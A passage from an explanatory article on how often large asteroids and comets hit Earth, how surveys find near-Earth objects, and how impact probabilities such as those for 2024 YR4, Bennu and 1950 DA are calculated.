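| Older estimate | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| With the number corrected | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| With odds for large asteroids | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| With the long-term average number | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Nesvorný and Roig's final estimate of 0.8 ± 0.3 impacts per billion years therefore matters more than the corrected odds. Renu Malhotra and David Minton had found about one per billion years in an earlier simulation, *Dynamical erosion of the asteroid belt*, which did not include the drift caused by sunlight.

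Lunar craters seem to point to a much higher rate, but there is good reason to trust that estimate less for bodies this large. A widely used formula by Gerhard Neukum and colleagues implies that asteroids over 10 km wide hit Earth 6 to 18 times per billion years. Young lunar surfaces have few large craters, so Neukum's group had to count those on ancient ground and assume that the rate for large bodies had declined over time in the same way as the rate for small ones. Nesvorný and Roig argue that the rate for large bodies fell more steeply, because sunlight still delivers small asteroids to Earth efficiently but not large ones. They did not test the formula by counting craters again.

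In 2021 the estimate went up again. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi simulated smaller asteroids as well, down to 5 km, and counted actual collisions with the planets. Over a simulated billion years, 49 asteroids hit Earth. The simulation included three copies of each real asteroid, so dividing by three gives about 16 impacts.

But the simulation produced too few near-Earth asteroids. It averaged 6.3 that were over 5 km wide, while astronomers know of 17, and the chance of a difference that large was less than 1 in 100,000. The team then assumed that asteroids near a resonance are drifting toward it. This is reasonable because any drifting away would have started inside the resonance, which would have removed them long ago. The average rose to 12.6, and the chance of seeing 17 or more rose to 11%. The impact rate also doubled, so the team gives a range of 16 to 32 impacts per billion years for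 bodies over 5 km wide and 2 to 4 for bodies over 10 km.

| Width of asteroid | Impacts per billion years | Average interval | Odds per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 1,510–1,740 | 570,000–660,000 years | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Over 5 km | 16–32 | 31–62 million years | 1 in 310,000 to 625,000 |
| Over 10 km | 2–4 | 250–500 million years | 1 in 2.5 to 5 million |

These are long-run odds, before allowing for what surveys have already ruled out for the coming century.

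The figure for 5 km has some independent support, since *NEOMOD 3* gives about 30 impacts per billion years. The figure for 10 km, two impacts per billion years, is weaker because it rests on only about six recorded hits, with three copies of each asteroid. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi suggest that the 2017 estimate was lower because it used an approximate formula for collisions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the hits recorded directly in the 2017 simulations also gave only about 0.9 per billion years. The new rate could also be too high, since the number of large asteroids that hit Earth falls by a third to a half if they break up when they pass close to the Sun.

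At 2 to 4 impacts per billion years, the chance that at least one body over 10 km wide hit Earth in the past 100 million years is roughly 20 to 40%, so the timing of Chicxulub is only mildly surprising. Kaiho and Oshima argue that an asteroid this large causes a mass extinction only if it hits the most dangerous 13% of Earth's surface. At the same rate, one or two such bodies should have hit Earth in the past 540 million years. If each had a 13% chance of causing a mass extinction, the chance of at least one such extinction would be only 13 to 25%. Chicxulub did cause one, which is mild evidence that more than 13% of the surface is dangerous.

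### How often do long-period comets hit?

Nearly all long-period comets are too far away to see, so astronomers cannot count them the same way. Instead, they estimate how many pass inside Earth's orbit each year and multiply that number by the chance that a single passage ends in a collision.

A comet's chance of hitting Earth on each passage depends mostly on geometry. Earth's disc covers a little under half a billionth of a sphere with a radius of 1 au, and a comet that passes inside Earth's orbit crosses that sphere twice. Slanted paths and Earth's own motion multiply this chance by about two and a half. *The cometary impactor flux at the Earth* (Weissman, 2007) gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per passage, and *Collisions in the solar system. V* (1993) recommends (3 ± 1) × 10⁻⁹.

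The number of comets is much less certain. Salotti cites an estimate that 6.2 long-period comets over 1 km wide come within 3 au of the Sun each year, and that 16% of them pass inside Earth's orbit. That is about one a year:

1 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per year

On average, then, a long-period comet over 1 km wide would hit Earth every 420 million years, a chance of about 1 in 4.2 million per century. Asteroids over 1 km wide hit more than 600 times as often, so long-period comets would account for only about 0.15% of impacts by bodies of that size.

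Most published estimates of comets' share of impacts are higher. Weissman puts the impact rate for comets of all kinds at a few per cent of the rate for near-Earth asteroids. He also reports that 6% of near-Earth asteroids may have started as Jupiter-family comets, but this is a share of the asteroid population, not of impacts. *Comet Hazard to the Earth* cites a 1994 estimate that active and extinct periodic comets make about 20% of craters over 20 km wide. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi, however, put the share of impacts from dormant Jupiter-family comets below 1%.

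Part of the gap comes from adding different kinds of comets together. Weissman estimates that long-period comets hit once every 38 million years, Jupiter-family comets once every 15 million, and Halley-type comets once every 52 to 176 million. Together they hit about once every 9 million years. That is 7% of the *NEOMOD 3* rate for bodies over 1 km wide, though the two rates aren't fairly comparable because nobody knows how many of the comets are that large. Of six Earth-crossing Jupiter-family comets with measured sizes, the smallest is about 340 m wide.

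The count of long-period comets explains most of the rest. Weissman uses 11 a year, a 1967 estimate for comets above a certain total brightness. Observers at the time saw only two or three of those a year, and the estimate assumes they missed the others, many of which passed behind the Sun. The table compares several counts.

| Source | Comets included | Number per year inside Earth's orbit | Average interval between impacts |
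|---|---|---|---|
| Salotti | Over 1 km wide | About 1 | 420 million years |
| Fernández and Ip | Brighter than magnitude 10.5 | About 3 | 140 million years |
| *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* | Over 2 km wide | About 2 | 150 million years |
| *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* | Over about 40 m wide | 8 | 40 million years |
| Weissman | Brighter than magnitude 11 | 11 | 38 million years |

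The second row uses the count in Fernández and Ip (1991), *Statistical and Evolutionary Aspects of Cometary Orbits*, with Weissman's odds per passage. The magnitudes in the second and last rows are for the whole comet, including its cloud of gas and dust, and Weissman says there is no good way to convert them to the size of the nucleus. *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* shows how much the size limit matters, since most of its eight comets a year are too small to do worldwide harm. But its rate for comets over 2 km wide is still almost three times Salotti's rate for comets over 1 km, so the two sources differ on sizes or numbers, and probably both.

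Comets are also hard to count because they may fade, either breaking up or ceasing to give off gas after a few returns. Weissman takes 2.2 new comets a year and assumes an average of five passages each, which brings the total back to 11. Salotti cites a model in which 95% of comets last about six orbits while the rest never fade. Any comets that survive as dark, inactive bodies could still hit Earth, but the usual counts miss them. Searches have found few such bodies on suitable orbits, which suggests that most faded comets have fallen apart.

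The rate also varies over time. When a star passes through the Oort cloud, it can send a shower of comets toward the Sun for 2 to 3 million years. Weissman estimates that such showers double the long-run rate, but Earth is not in one now. *On the coincidence between the close passage of HD7977 and the Pliocene-Pleistocene* (2025) models a star that passed the Sun about 2.5 million years ago. If the star came close enough, the impact rate rose more than tenfold, and about five comets 1 km wide could have hit Earth within a million years. That is about 2,000 times the rate from Salotti's count, so the model must also include far more comets in normal times. Feng and Bailer-Jones (2014), in *Exploring the role of the Sun's motion in terrestrial comet impacts*, found that comets sent inward as the Sun moves through the Galaxy explain only a small fraction of Earth's craters from the past 250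 million years.

Comets probably make up a larger share of extinction-scale strikes, but estimates for them are even further apart. In one model that Salotti uses, the number of comets falls with the 3.5th power of their width. Comets over 10 km wide would then be about 3,000 times rarer than those over 1 km, and one at least 27 km wide would pass inside Earth's orbit only about once in 100,000 years. But Comet Hale-Bopp, estimated to be 27 to 42 km wide, did so in 1997, so large comets are probably much more common than this model implies. Siraj and Loeb estimate that an intact comet big enough to match Chicxulub hits Earth once every 3.8 to 11 billion years, which would make comets responsible for about 2 to 12% of extinction-scale strikes.

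## How are large asteroids found, and how many are still missing?

Astronomers have found most of the large near-Earth asteroids and calculated their paths, so they can estimate the risk for the coming century better than a long-run impact rate can. The remaining danger from large asteroids comes mostly from those nobody has found, so it depends largely on how many of them there are.

### From a moving dot to an orbit

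A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night, usually within an hour or so. An asteroid shifts slightly against the stars from one image to the next. Software picks out the moving points and links each one's positions into a short track, called a tracklet. Pan-STARRS, a survey on the Hawaiian island of Maui, uses two 1.8 m telescopes. Each camera covers 7 square degrees, about 35 times the area of the full Moon.

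One night's tracklet is too short to give a reliable orbit, because a near object and a far one can leave almost the same track over an hour. An orbit has six elements and each position on the sky supplies two numbers, so astronomers need at least three positions, preferably from different nights. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict rule used at the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. The observatory's software counts an object as discovered only if it has tracklets from three nights within 15 days, each with at least two detections no more than 90 minutes apart. Other surveys report a tracklet after one night and rely on other telescopes to find the object again.

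Observers send the positions of the objects they see to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. NASA says the center collects and verifies reports from around the world. A preliminary orbit predicts where an object will be over the next few nights, so that others can observe it again. Without these further observations, astronomers may lose it. According to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2026*, Charles Messier discovered Lexell's Comet, probably the first known near-Earth object, in 1770, and astronomers later lost it.

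The last step is to calculate where the object was in earlier years and look for it in old images. For example, Gustav Witt discovered Eros, the first known near-Earth asteroid, in Berlin in August 1898, and astronomers at Harvard then found it on photographs going back to 1893. A few old positions can improve a calculated orbit more than weeks of new ones, because they cover a much longer stretch of the object's path.

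### Three decades of searching

In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international network of telescopes to find asteroids over 1 km wide. Two years later, pieces of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and a few left scars larger than Earth in its atmosphere. Congress took notice, and in 1998 it ordered NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids of that size, with the goal of finding 90% within ten years. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). Surveys reached 90% around 2011, a few years late.

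By then Congress had set NASA a much harder goal in a 2005 law, to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m wide by 2020. NASA is still about 45 percentage points short, according to *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The office that coordinates the search has one full-time federal employee.

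ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 known near-Earth comets of all sizes. Observers had found 2,698 of these objects since January, a few hundred fewer than by the same time in 2025. A few telescopes make most of the discoveries. ESA credits the two Pan-STARRS telescopes with 42% of the 5,000 near-Earth asteroids that brought the total to 40,000 in November 2025, and the Catalina Sky Survey's main telescope in Arizona with 26%. Nearly all the new finds are small, so the growing total is a poor guide to how many large asteroids remain undiscovered.

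### How do astronomers count what they have not seen?

Survey completeness is the share of all objects above a given size that astronomers have found. They know how many they have found, but they must estimate the total. The simplest method uses the objects that a survey detects again:

completeness ≈ known objects detected / all objects detected

Suppose a telescope scans the sky for a year without using the catalogue and detects 200 asteroids over 1 km wide. If 190 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete.

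The method works only if the missing asteroids are as easy to detect as the known ones, and they usually aren't. If there were 900 asteroids that were easy to see and 50 that always stayed close to the Sun in the sky, surveys would eventually find the 900 and then detect only known objects. The formula would give 100%, although the true figure would be about 95%. More detailed estimates therefore calculate the odds of detection separately for each kind of orbit, as *NEOMOD 2* does.

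The latest official figures that split the count by size are in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Width | Found | Estimated still missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, gave a slightly lower share for the second row, about 40% of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026).

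The first row looks odd because *NEOMOD 3* estimates that only 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects are over 1 km wide, fewer than NASA says astronomers have already found. This is probably because NASA's count is based on brightness and assumes one typical albedo for every asteroid. NASA's implied total of 924 is close to the *NEOMOD 2* estimate of 936 ± 29 objects with an absolute magnitude (H) below 17.75. The 874 known asteroids are 93% of the *NEOMOD 2* estimate, or 91 to 96% within its margin of error.

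A count based on brightness includes some pale asteroids less than 1 km wide and leaves out some dark ones that are wider. An asteroid of magnitude 18.5 with an albedo of 0.03 is 1.5 km wide but would not be counted. The figure of 50 missing is also less precise than it looks, because the brightness revisions of 2022–23 alone cut the number of known objects by about 50.

### Does any known asteroid of this size cross Earth's orbit?

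No known near-Earth asteroid about 10 km wide or more crosses Earth's orbit. The table also includes Eric and Ivar, which are a little smaller but appeared in older lists of 10 km asteroids.

| Asteroid | Approximate width (km) | Year discovered | Orbital period (years) | Perihelion (au) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganymed | 38 | 1924 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Don Quixote | 18 | 1983 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Eros | 17 | 1898 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
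| Eric | 8 | 1990 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Ivar | 8 | 1929 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Earth is never more than 1.02 au from the Sun. All five asteroids stay farther out than that, so they are classed as Amors. The planets' gravity slowly changes the asteroids' orbits, and Eros may begin to cross Earth's orbit within a few million years, but such a change cannot happen within centuries. The largest known asteroid that does cross Earth's orbit is probably Sisyphus, which is about 7 km wide.

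The known asteroids also give a rough idea of how many large ones are missing. Astronomers know of 17 that are over 5 km wide and three that are over 10 km, if Don Quixote counts as an asteroid. If the 50 missing asteroids had the same mix of sizes as the 874 known ones, about one of them would be over 5 km wide. The expected number over 10 km would be 0.17, or roughly a one-in-six chance that there is one. Both estimates are probably too high, because larger asteroids are easier to find.

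### Where could a large one be hiding?

How far away a telescope can detect an asteroid depends on how bright it looks from Earth. With its sunlit side in full view, its apparent magnitude is

m = H + 5 log₁₀(r × Δ)

where r is its distance from the Sun and Δ its distance from Earth, both in au. A higher m means a fainter object, and the best of the older surveys reach about 22.

An asteroid 10 km wide with an albedo of only 0.04 has an absolute magnitude (H) of 14.1. At 5 au from the Sun, nearly as far out as Jupiter, and 4 au from Earth, its apparent magnitude is 14.1 + 6.5 = 20.6, which is still bright enough to detect. An equally dark asteroid 140 m wide has an H of 23.4 and would have to come within about 0.4 au of Earth to reach magnitude 22.

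Most large near-Earth asteroids circle the Sun in five years or less and hardly ever go much beyond 5 au. A 10 km asteroid of this kind would be bright enough to detect almost anywhere on its orbit, whenever Earth was on the same side of the Sun. It would have come back at least five times since 1998, so the surveys are very unlikely to have missed it.

Smaller asteroids have more places to hide. Telescopes on the ground cannot look close to the Sun, except briefly at twilight. Scott Sheppard of the Carnegie Institution for Science, who searches at twilight, told The Verge in 2022 that 10 to 30 asteroids over 1 km wide remained to be found and that most of them would stay near the Sun. (He also said that surveys had found 95% of about 1,000, which would leave 50.)

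His team had just announced 2022 AP7, an asteroid about 1.5 km wide that does cross Earth's orbit. It takes almost exactly five years to circle the Sun, so each time it comes in close, Earth is in the same part of its own orbit, on the far side of the Sun. At the outer end of its path, the asteroid is too faint for most surveys. An asteroid 10 km wide would be bright enough to see even there.

A dark surface makes an asteroid harder to find only if the asteroid is already near the limit of detection. An asteroid with an albedo of 0.03 reflects less than a fifth as much light as one of the same size with an albedo of 0.17, a difference of about 1.9 magnitudes. That difference often determines whether a survey finds a 140 m asteroid, but rarely whether it finds a 10 km one.

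Large bodies are hardest to find when their orbits are long. In the autumn of 2026, astronomers announced P/2026 R2 (Leonard), a Halley-type comet on a steeply tilted 22-year orbit. It was the first new near-Earth comet in more than two years, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). Its orbit has a semi-major axis of nearly 8 au, so the comet spends most of its time beyond Saturn. A body with a period of more than about 30 years may not have come near the Sun since the large surveys began.

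Bodies on steeply tilted orbits are harder to find because they travel far above or below the plane in which most asteroids move. One that approaches from the far south can stay out of view of the telescopes in Arizona and Hawaii. A worn-out comet on such an orbit would be even harder to spot because it has no bright cloud of gas around it. Searches have found few of these dark bodies, but most of them have had at most one chance to be seen, so the low count is weaker evidence of how many exist than the near-complete catalogue is for ordinary asteroids.

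### What will the new telescopes add?

The Rubin Observatory has been fully operational since late June 2026 and will scan the southern sky for ten years with an 8.4 m mirror. A 30-second exposure typically reaches magnitude 24, about six times fainter than Pan-STARRS can see. A dark asteroid 10 km wide would be visible out to roughly 10 au, a little beyond Saturn's orbit. Simulations cited by Cheng and colleagues predict that Rubin will detect about 53% of all near-Earth objects over 140 m wide during the ten years, including many that astronomers already know about.

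NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA is building, will search for objects that are hard to find from the ground. It will operate about 1.5 million km from Earth, toward the Sun. A 6 m long sunshade will let it observe much closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. It will also detect dark asteroids by the heat they give off. According to NASA, astronomers can work out an asteroid's temperature by measuring that heat in two infrared bands. The temperature determines how much heat each square metre of the surface gives off, so they can then calculate the asteroid's size from its total heat. This method depends much less on albedo than estimates from visible light do.

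The telescope will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). NASA OIG gives 2028, which may just be the date NASA formally committed to, since *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* puts the late-2027 target several months ahead of that commitment. The telescope will need 10 to 12 years after launch to reach the goal of finding 90% of objects over 140 m, so it will get there in the late 2030s at the earliest.

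### Would Rubin see an impactor coming?

A survey that finds half of all near-Earth objects may find a different share of those that will hit Earth. Real impacts are too rare to test this, so Cheng and colleagues simulated them. They took 135,000 simulated asteroids from a population based on *NEOMOD 3* and looked for orbits that pass close to Earth's. They then shifted the timing of each of those asteroids so that it reached the crossing at the same moment as Earth. This produced 17,424 impactors, with impact dates spread evenly over Rubin's ten-year survey. Finally, they used a survey simulator to calculate which impactors Rubin would photograph, detect and link.

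| Width | Impactors simulated | Share discovered | Median warning if discovered | Share discovered over a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 14,419 | 10.5% | 12 days | 0.4% |
| 20–50 m | 2,747 | 26.8% | 22 days | 2.1% |
| 50–140 m | 199 | 50.3% | 106 days | 10.1% |
| Over 140 m | 59 | 79.7% | 1,218 days | 39.0% |

The warning time starts when the software links the detections, before anyone could know that the object will hit. The median of 1,218 days (3.3 years) excludes impactors that Rubin never discovered. Of all the impactors over 140 m, including those it missed, Rubin discovered only 39% more than a year before impact.

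The 79.7% figure is based on 47 of only 59 impactors, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. The paper also gives warning times for only 38 of those 47, or 64% of the full 59, and does not explain what happened to the other nine. Perhaps the simulator linked them only after their impact dates. This is possible because the method requires an asteroid to pass within 0.04 au of Earth, not to hit it, so most would continue past. If so, the share discovered in time is closer to 64% than to 80%.

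Rubin failed to discover 12 of the large impactors. About ten of these were bright enough for it to detect at least once, but it didn't detect them often enough to link the detections. A telescope that photographs the same part of the sky more often could help. Cheng and colleagues tested one modelled on the Argus Array, a planned survey that will photograph the whole visible sky every minute or so. It discovered 36 of the 59, mostly with much less warning than Rubin because it cannot detect such faint objects.

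The largest impactor in the simulation was 2.2 km wide, and most were far smaller, so none of these figures applies to an asteroid 10 km wide. An asteroid that size reflects about 5,000 times as much sunlight as one 140 m wide with the same albedo, so a survey would have many more chances to detect it.

The simulation also starts with an empty catalogue and includes only what Rubin would find by itself within ten years, so no warning can be longer than ten years. When the team left out impacts from roughly the first two years of the survey, the median warning for the largest group rose by 233 days. Real searches for large asteroids have been running for nearly three decades, so an ordinary near-Earth asteroid 10 km wide would almost certainly already be catalogued, with an orbit that astronomers could project far into the future.

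## How far ahead can an asteroid impact be predicted?

Astronomers can reliably calculate the positions of most large near-Earth asteroids for the next century or two, and they can often rule out an impact for much longer. The main limit is close passes by planets, which magnify small errors in the calculated orbit.

### From observations to a range of orbits

Each observation of an asteroid gives its direction in the sky, with a small error. A good survey image is accurate to about 0.2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which corresponds to about 145 km for an asteroid 1 au away. No orbit passes exactly through every measured position, so astronomers look for the one that comes closest overall. They calculate

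Q = Σ (observed − predicted)² / σ²

where σ is the expected error of each measurement, so precise observations count for more than rough ones. The orbit with the lowest Q is the best fit, but many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. Together they form a region with six dimensions, one for each orbital element. The true orbit is more likely to lie near the middle of the region than near its edge.

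Over time, the region of possible positions stretches along the asteroid's path. Suppose the semi-major axis is uncertain by 100 km. A wider orbit takes longer to complete, so each lap adds about 940 km (3π times the uncertainty) to how far ahead of or behind the prediction the asteroid could be. An asteroid with a semi-major axis of 2.5 au completes about 25 laps in a century, so by then it could be 24,000 km ahead or behind, nearly twice the width of Earth, even though the size of its orbit is still uncertain by only 100 km. Astronomers therefore usually know an asteroid's path much better than when it will reach a given point on that path.

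An asteroid's impact probability is the share of its possible orbits that lead to a collision, with likelier orbits counting for more. The probability reflects astronomers' incomplete knowledge of the orbit, since the asteroid is on a single path that either hits Earth or misses.

### How Sentry-II searches for impacts

JPL's automatic system, Sentry-II, searches the region for impacts over the next 100 years (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021, *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*). It first draws 10,000 sample orbits, called virtual asteroids, from the region and computes the path of each for a century. It then records every pass within 0.1 au of Earth and groups the passes by date.

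Usually none of the samples hits Earth. If the chance of an impact is 3 in 10 million, the expected number of hits among 10,000 samples is 0.003. But a zone with a radius of 0.1 au is more than 2,000 times as wide as Earth, and the possible positions lie roughly along a line, so several samples should pass through the zone. Sentry-II uses those samples as starting points.

For each group of passes, the system refits the orbit with an added, made-up observation that the asteroid hits Earth on that date. The fit moves the orbit step by step toward an impact while keeping it as close as possible to the real observations. For the asteroid 2000 SB45, one search began with a sample that passed 75,000 km from Earth's center and reached an impact in 2080 after about two steps. Another search, for 2073, got no closer than about 10,000 km, because the real observations ruled out anything nearer.

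The last step is to estimate how much of the region leads to the impact. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10 million with purely random samples would take tens of millions of orbits. Sentry-II instead draws up to 100,000 samples from near the impacting orbit, so that roughly half of them hit, and weights each hit by how well its orbit fits the real observations. Roa and colleagues estimate that the system finds 99% of possible impacts with a probability of 3 in 10 million, but fewer than 20% of those with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

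They also checked Sentry-II against simulations with 10 million random orbits per asteroid. Both methods gave 2010 RF12, a very small asteroid, a 4.8% chance of hitting Earth within a century. ESA and a group in Pisa run separate monitoring systems. *NEOForCE* (2025) describes another, which found nearly all the possible impacts that Sentry-II had listed with a probability above 1 in 10 million for five test asteroids. This agreement is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that the observations are free of errors, since all the systems depend on much the same data.

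ESA's risk list had 2,221 objects in December 2026, about 5% of known near-Earth objects. The list includes any object with a nonzero impact probability, and most of the probabilities are tiny.

### Why did the odds for 2024 YR4 rise before they fell?

On 27 December 2024 the ATLAS survey's telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m wide. The monitoring systems quickly found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The early values in the table come from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025), and those for 18 to 20 February come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The last value is NASA's, as reported in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025).

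| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 21 January | About 0.5% |
| 27 January | Just over 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

The probability rose because the range of possible positions shrank while Earth was still inside it. Suppose the range is 1.2 million km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations cut the range to 400,000 km and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. If later observations cut it to 100,000 km and Earth is outside, the chance falls to zero.

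ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as a well understood pattern. The rise was still a reason for concern because, if the calculations are sound, about three in every hundred asteroids that reach 3% will hit Earth. IAWN used the same reasoning to estimate how unusual the case was. Objects of this size hit about once every 5,000 years, so one should reach an impact probability of 1% about every 50 years.

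2024 YR4 also reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines an object's impact probability with its size. Only Apophis, an asteroid about 375 m wide, had ever rated higher. In late 2004, it appeared to have an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth 25 years later. The alarm ended within days, when astronomers found images of Apophis from three months before its discovery, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026).

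The earliest image of 2024 YR4 that the ATLAS team could find was taken only two days before its discovery, and the asteroid was badly smeared in it. Observers had to wait for new data while the asteroid faded. Moonlight prevented observations from 9 to 15 February, and afterwards only large telescopes could see the asteroid. Observations from those telescopes ruled out the threat in the second half of the month. Micheli and colleagues report that the last detection from the ground was on 23 March.

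By then there was still a chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, and the published numbers let readers check the probability by hand. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) measure where the asteroid will cross a plane through Earth's center in 2032. The 2025 data put the crossing point 269,000 ± 23,000 km to one side of Earth. To hit the Moon, the asteroid would have to cross between 257,870 and 260,500 km. About 4% of a bell curve with that center and width falls in that range, which matches the official 4% chance of a lunar impact.

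In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed the asteroid again, when it was too faint for any ground-based telescope. The new estimate was 280,610 ± 720 km. Its uncertainty was 32 times smaller than before, which put the Moon about 28 standard deviations away. If an equally precise estimate had fallen in the middle of the gap, the chance of a lunar impact would have risen to about 93%.

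de Wit and colleagues now expect 2024 YR4 to pass 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's center. It cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years, according to Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

Telescopes could follow an asteroid 10 km wide around much of its orbit, and archived images of it would probably go back decades. The estimated odds of an impact might still rise before they fell, but the uncertainty would probably last days or weeks rather than months.

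### What limits prediction?

A planet's gravity bends an asteroid's path more sharply the closer the asteroid passes, so two possible positions only 100 km apart before a flyby lead to slightly different orbits. Because these orbits have different periods, the positions separate much faster on each lap than they did before the flyby. After several flybys, the possible positions can cover the entire orbit.

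*The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which paths that start close together separate within decades for Apophis, within centuries for an asteroid called 1950 DA, and within tens of thousands of years for the much larger Eros. Slow flybys make an asteroid's path harder to predict than fast ones do, because the planet has longer to pull on the asteroid.

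A flyby can also set up a later impact. Suppose Earth's gravity changes an asteroid's period to exactly 1.2 years. The asteroid then completes five orbits in six years and returns to the same place just as Earth does. A keyhole is the small zone that an asteroid must pass through during one flyby to hit Earth on a later return. If the possible positions at the first flyby stretch over 10,000 km and the keyhole is 1 km wide, the chance of the later impact is about 1 in 10,000.

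Bennu, an asteroid about 490 m wide, will make such a flyby in 2135. *Orbit and Bulk Density of the OSIRIS-REx Target Asteroid (101955) Bennu* (2014) maps the keyholes for that date down to a width of 100 m. To know whether Bennu will pass through one, astronomers must predict its position more than a century ahead to within a few kilometers or less. At that precision, forces other than the planets' gravity also matter.

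### The Yarkovsky effect, Bennu and 1950 DA

The Yarkovsky effect, the recoil from an asteroid's own heat, shrinks Bennu's semi-major axis by 284.6 m a year, according to *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (2026). That sounds negligible, but a smaller orbit also has a shorter period, so the shift in position grows with the square of time:

shift ≈ 4.7 × drift × t² / P

where t is the time in years and P the orbital period in years. Bennu's period is about 1.2 years. Over the 109 years from 2026 to 2135, the effect moves it about 13,000 km along its path, roughly the width of Earth. To predict that shift, researchers need to know how the asteroid spins and how its surface stores heat. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft measured both at Bennu, along with its shape and roughness.

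Such measurements can rule out a predicted impact. In *Nongravitational perturbations and virtual impactors*, Spoto, Milani and colleagues (2014) estimated that another asteroid, 2009 FD, had a 0.27% chance of hitting Earth in 2185. Their estimate allowed for a wide range of possible drifts. Observations up to 2019 then showed that the actual drift was about 570 m a year, which ruled out the 2185 impact. One possible impact in 2190 remained, with odds of about 1 in 100 million.

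The drift caused by the Yarkovsky effect is inversely proportional to an asteroid's width. A 10 km asteroid otherwise like Bennu would drift only about 650 km by 2135. The effect therefore adds little uncertainty to predictions for extinction-scale bodies within a century.

Over many centuries, the Yarkovsky effect matters even for fairly large asteroids. 1950 DA is about 1.3 km wide, and its only known possible impact is in March 2880. Astronomers followed it for 17 days in 1950, lost it for half a century and found it again in December 2000. *Assessment of the 2880 impact threat from asteroid (29075) 1950 DA* (2013) concludes that the Yarkovsky effect will largely decide whether it hits. The asteroid's orbital period is 2.2 years, so by the formula above, an error of 8 m a year in the drift would shift its position by Earth's width by 2880. The planets it passes would magnify that shift.

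The estimated odds of 1950 DA hitting Earth have both risen and fallen. ESA's *Impact threat analysis update completed for 1950 DA* gives a 2001 estimate of up to 1 in 300 and a 2015 estimate of about 1 in 8,000. Space.com's *NASA downgrades a large asteroid's risk of impact in 2880* reports that NASA lowered its own estimate after an upgrade to Sentry better accounted for the Yarkovsky effect. The estimated odds later rose again. The table gives NASA's values from February 2025, as reproduced by R&D World.

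| Asteroid | Width | Years of possible impacts | Number of possible impacts | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennu | 490 m | 2178–2290 | 157 | 0.057% (1 in 1,750) |
| 1950 DA | 1.3 km | 2880 | 1 | 0.039% (1 in 2,600) |

The odds for 1950 DA have changed by a factor of more than 20 since 2001, so the current figure could easily change several-fold again. 1950 DA is the more dangerous of the two because of its size, but astronomers have more than 850 years left to measure its drift.

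### Looking a thousand years ahead

Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues developed a way to assess impact risk even for dates when an asteroid's position is no longer predictable. Their method relies on the fact that an impact requires both a very small minimum orbit intersection distance (MOID) and the right timing.

The time at which an asteroid will reach a given point on its orbit becomes unpredictable first, because the uncertainty in its position grows fastest along its path. The MOID depends on the orbit's shape and orientation, which change more slowly and predictably. If the MOID stays large for the next thousand years, the asteroid cannot hit Earth in that time, wherever it is along its orbit.

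The team took the 852 known near-Earth objects about 1 km wide or more, using orbits that JPL had calculated by September 2022. For each object, they sampled 21 orbits that fit the observations and followed them for 1,000 years. The calculation included the pull of the Sun, the planets, the Moon, Pluto and the largest main-belt asteroids. It included the Yarkovsky effect only for asteroids in which astronomers had detected it, so the timing of some others may be less certain than the results suggest.

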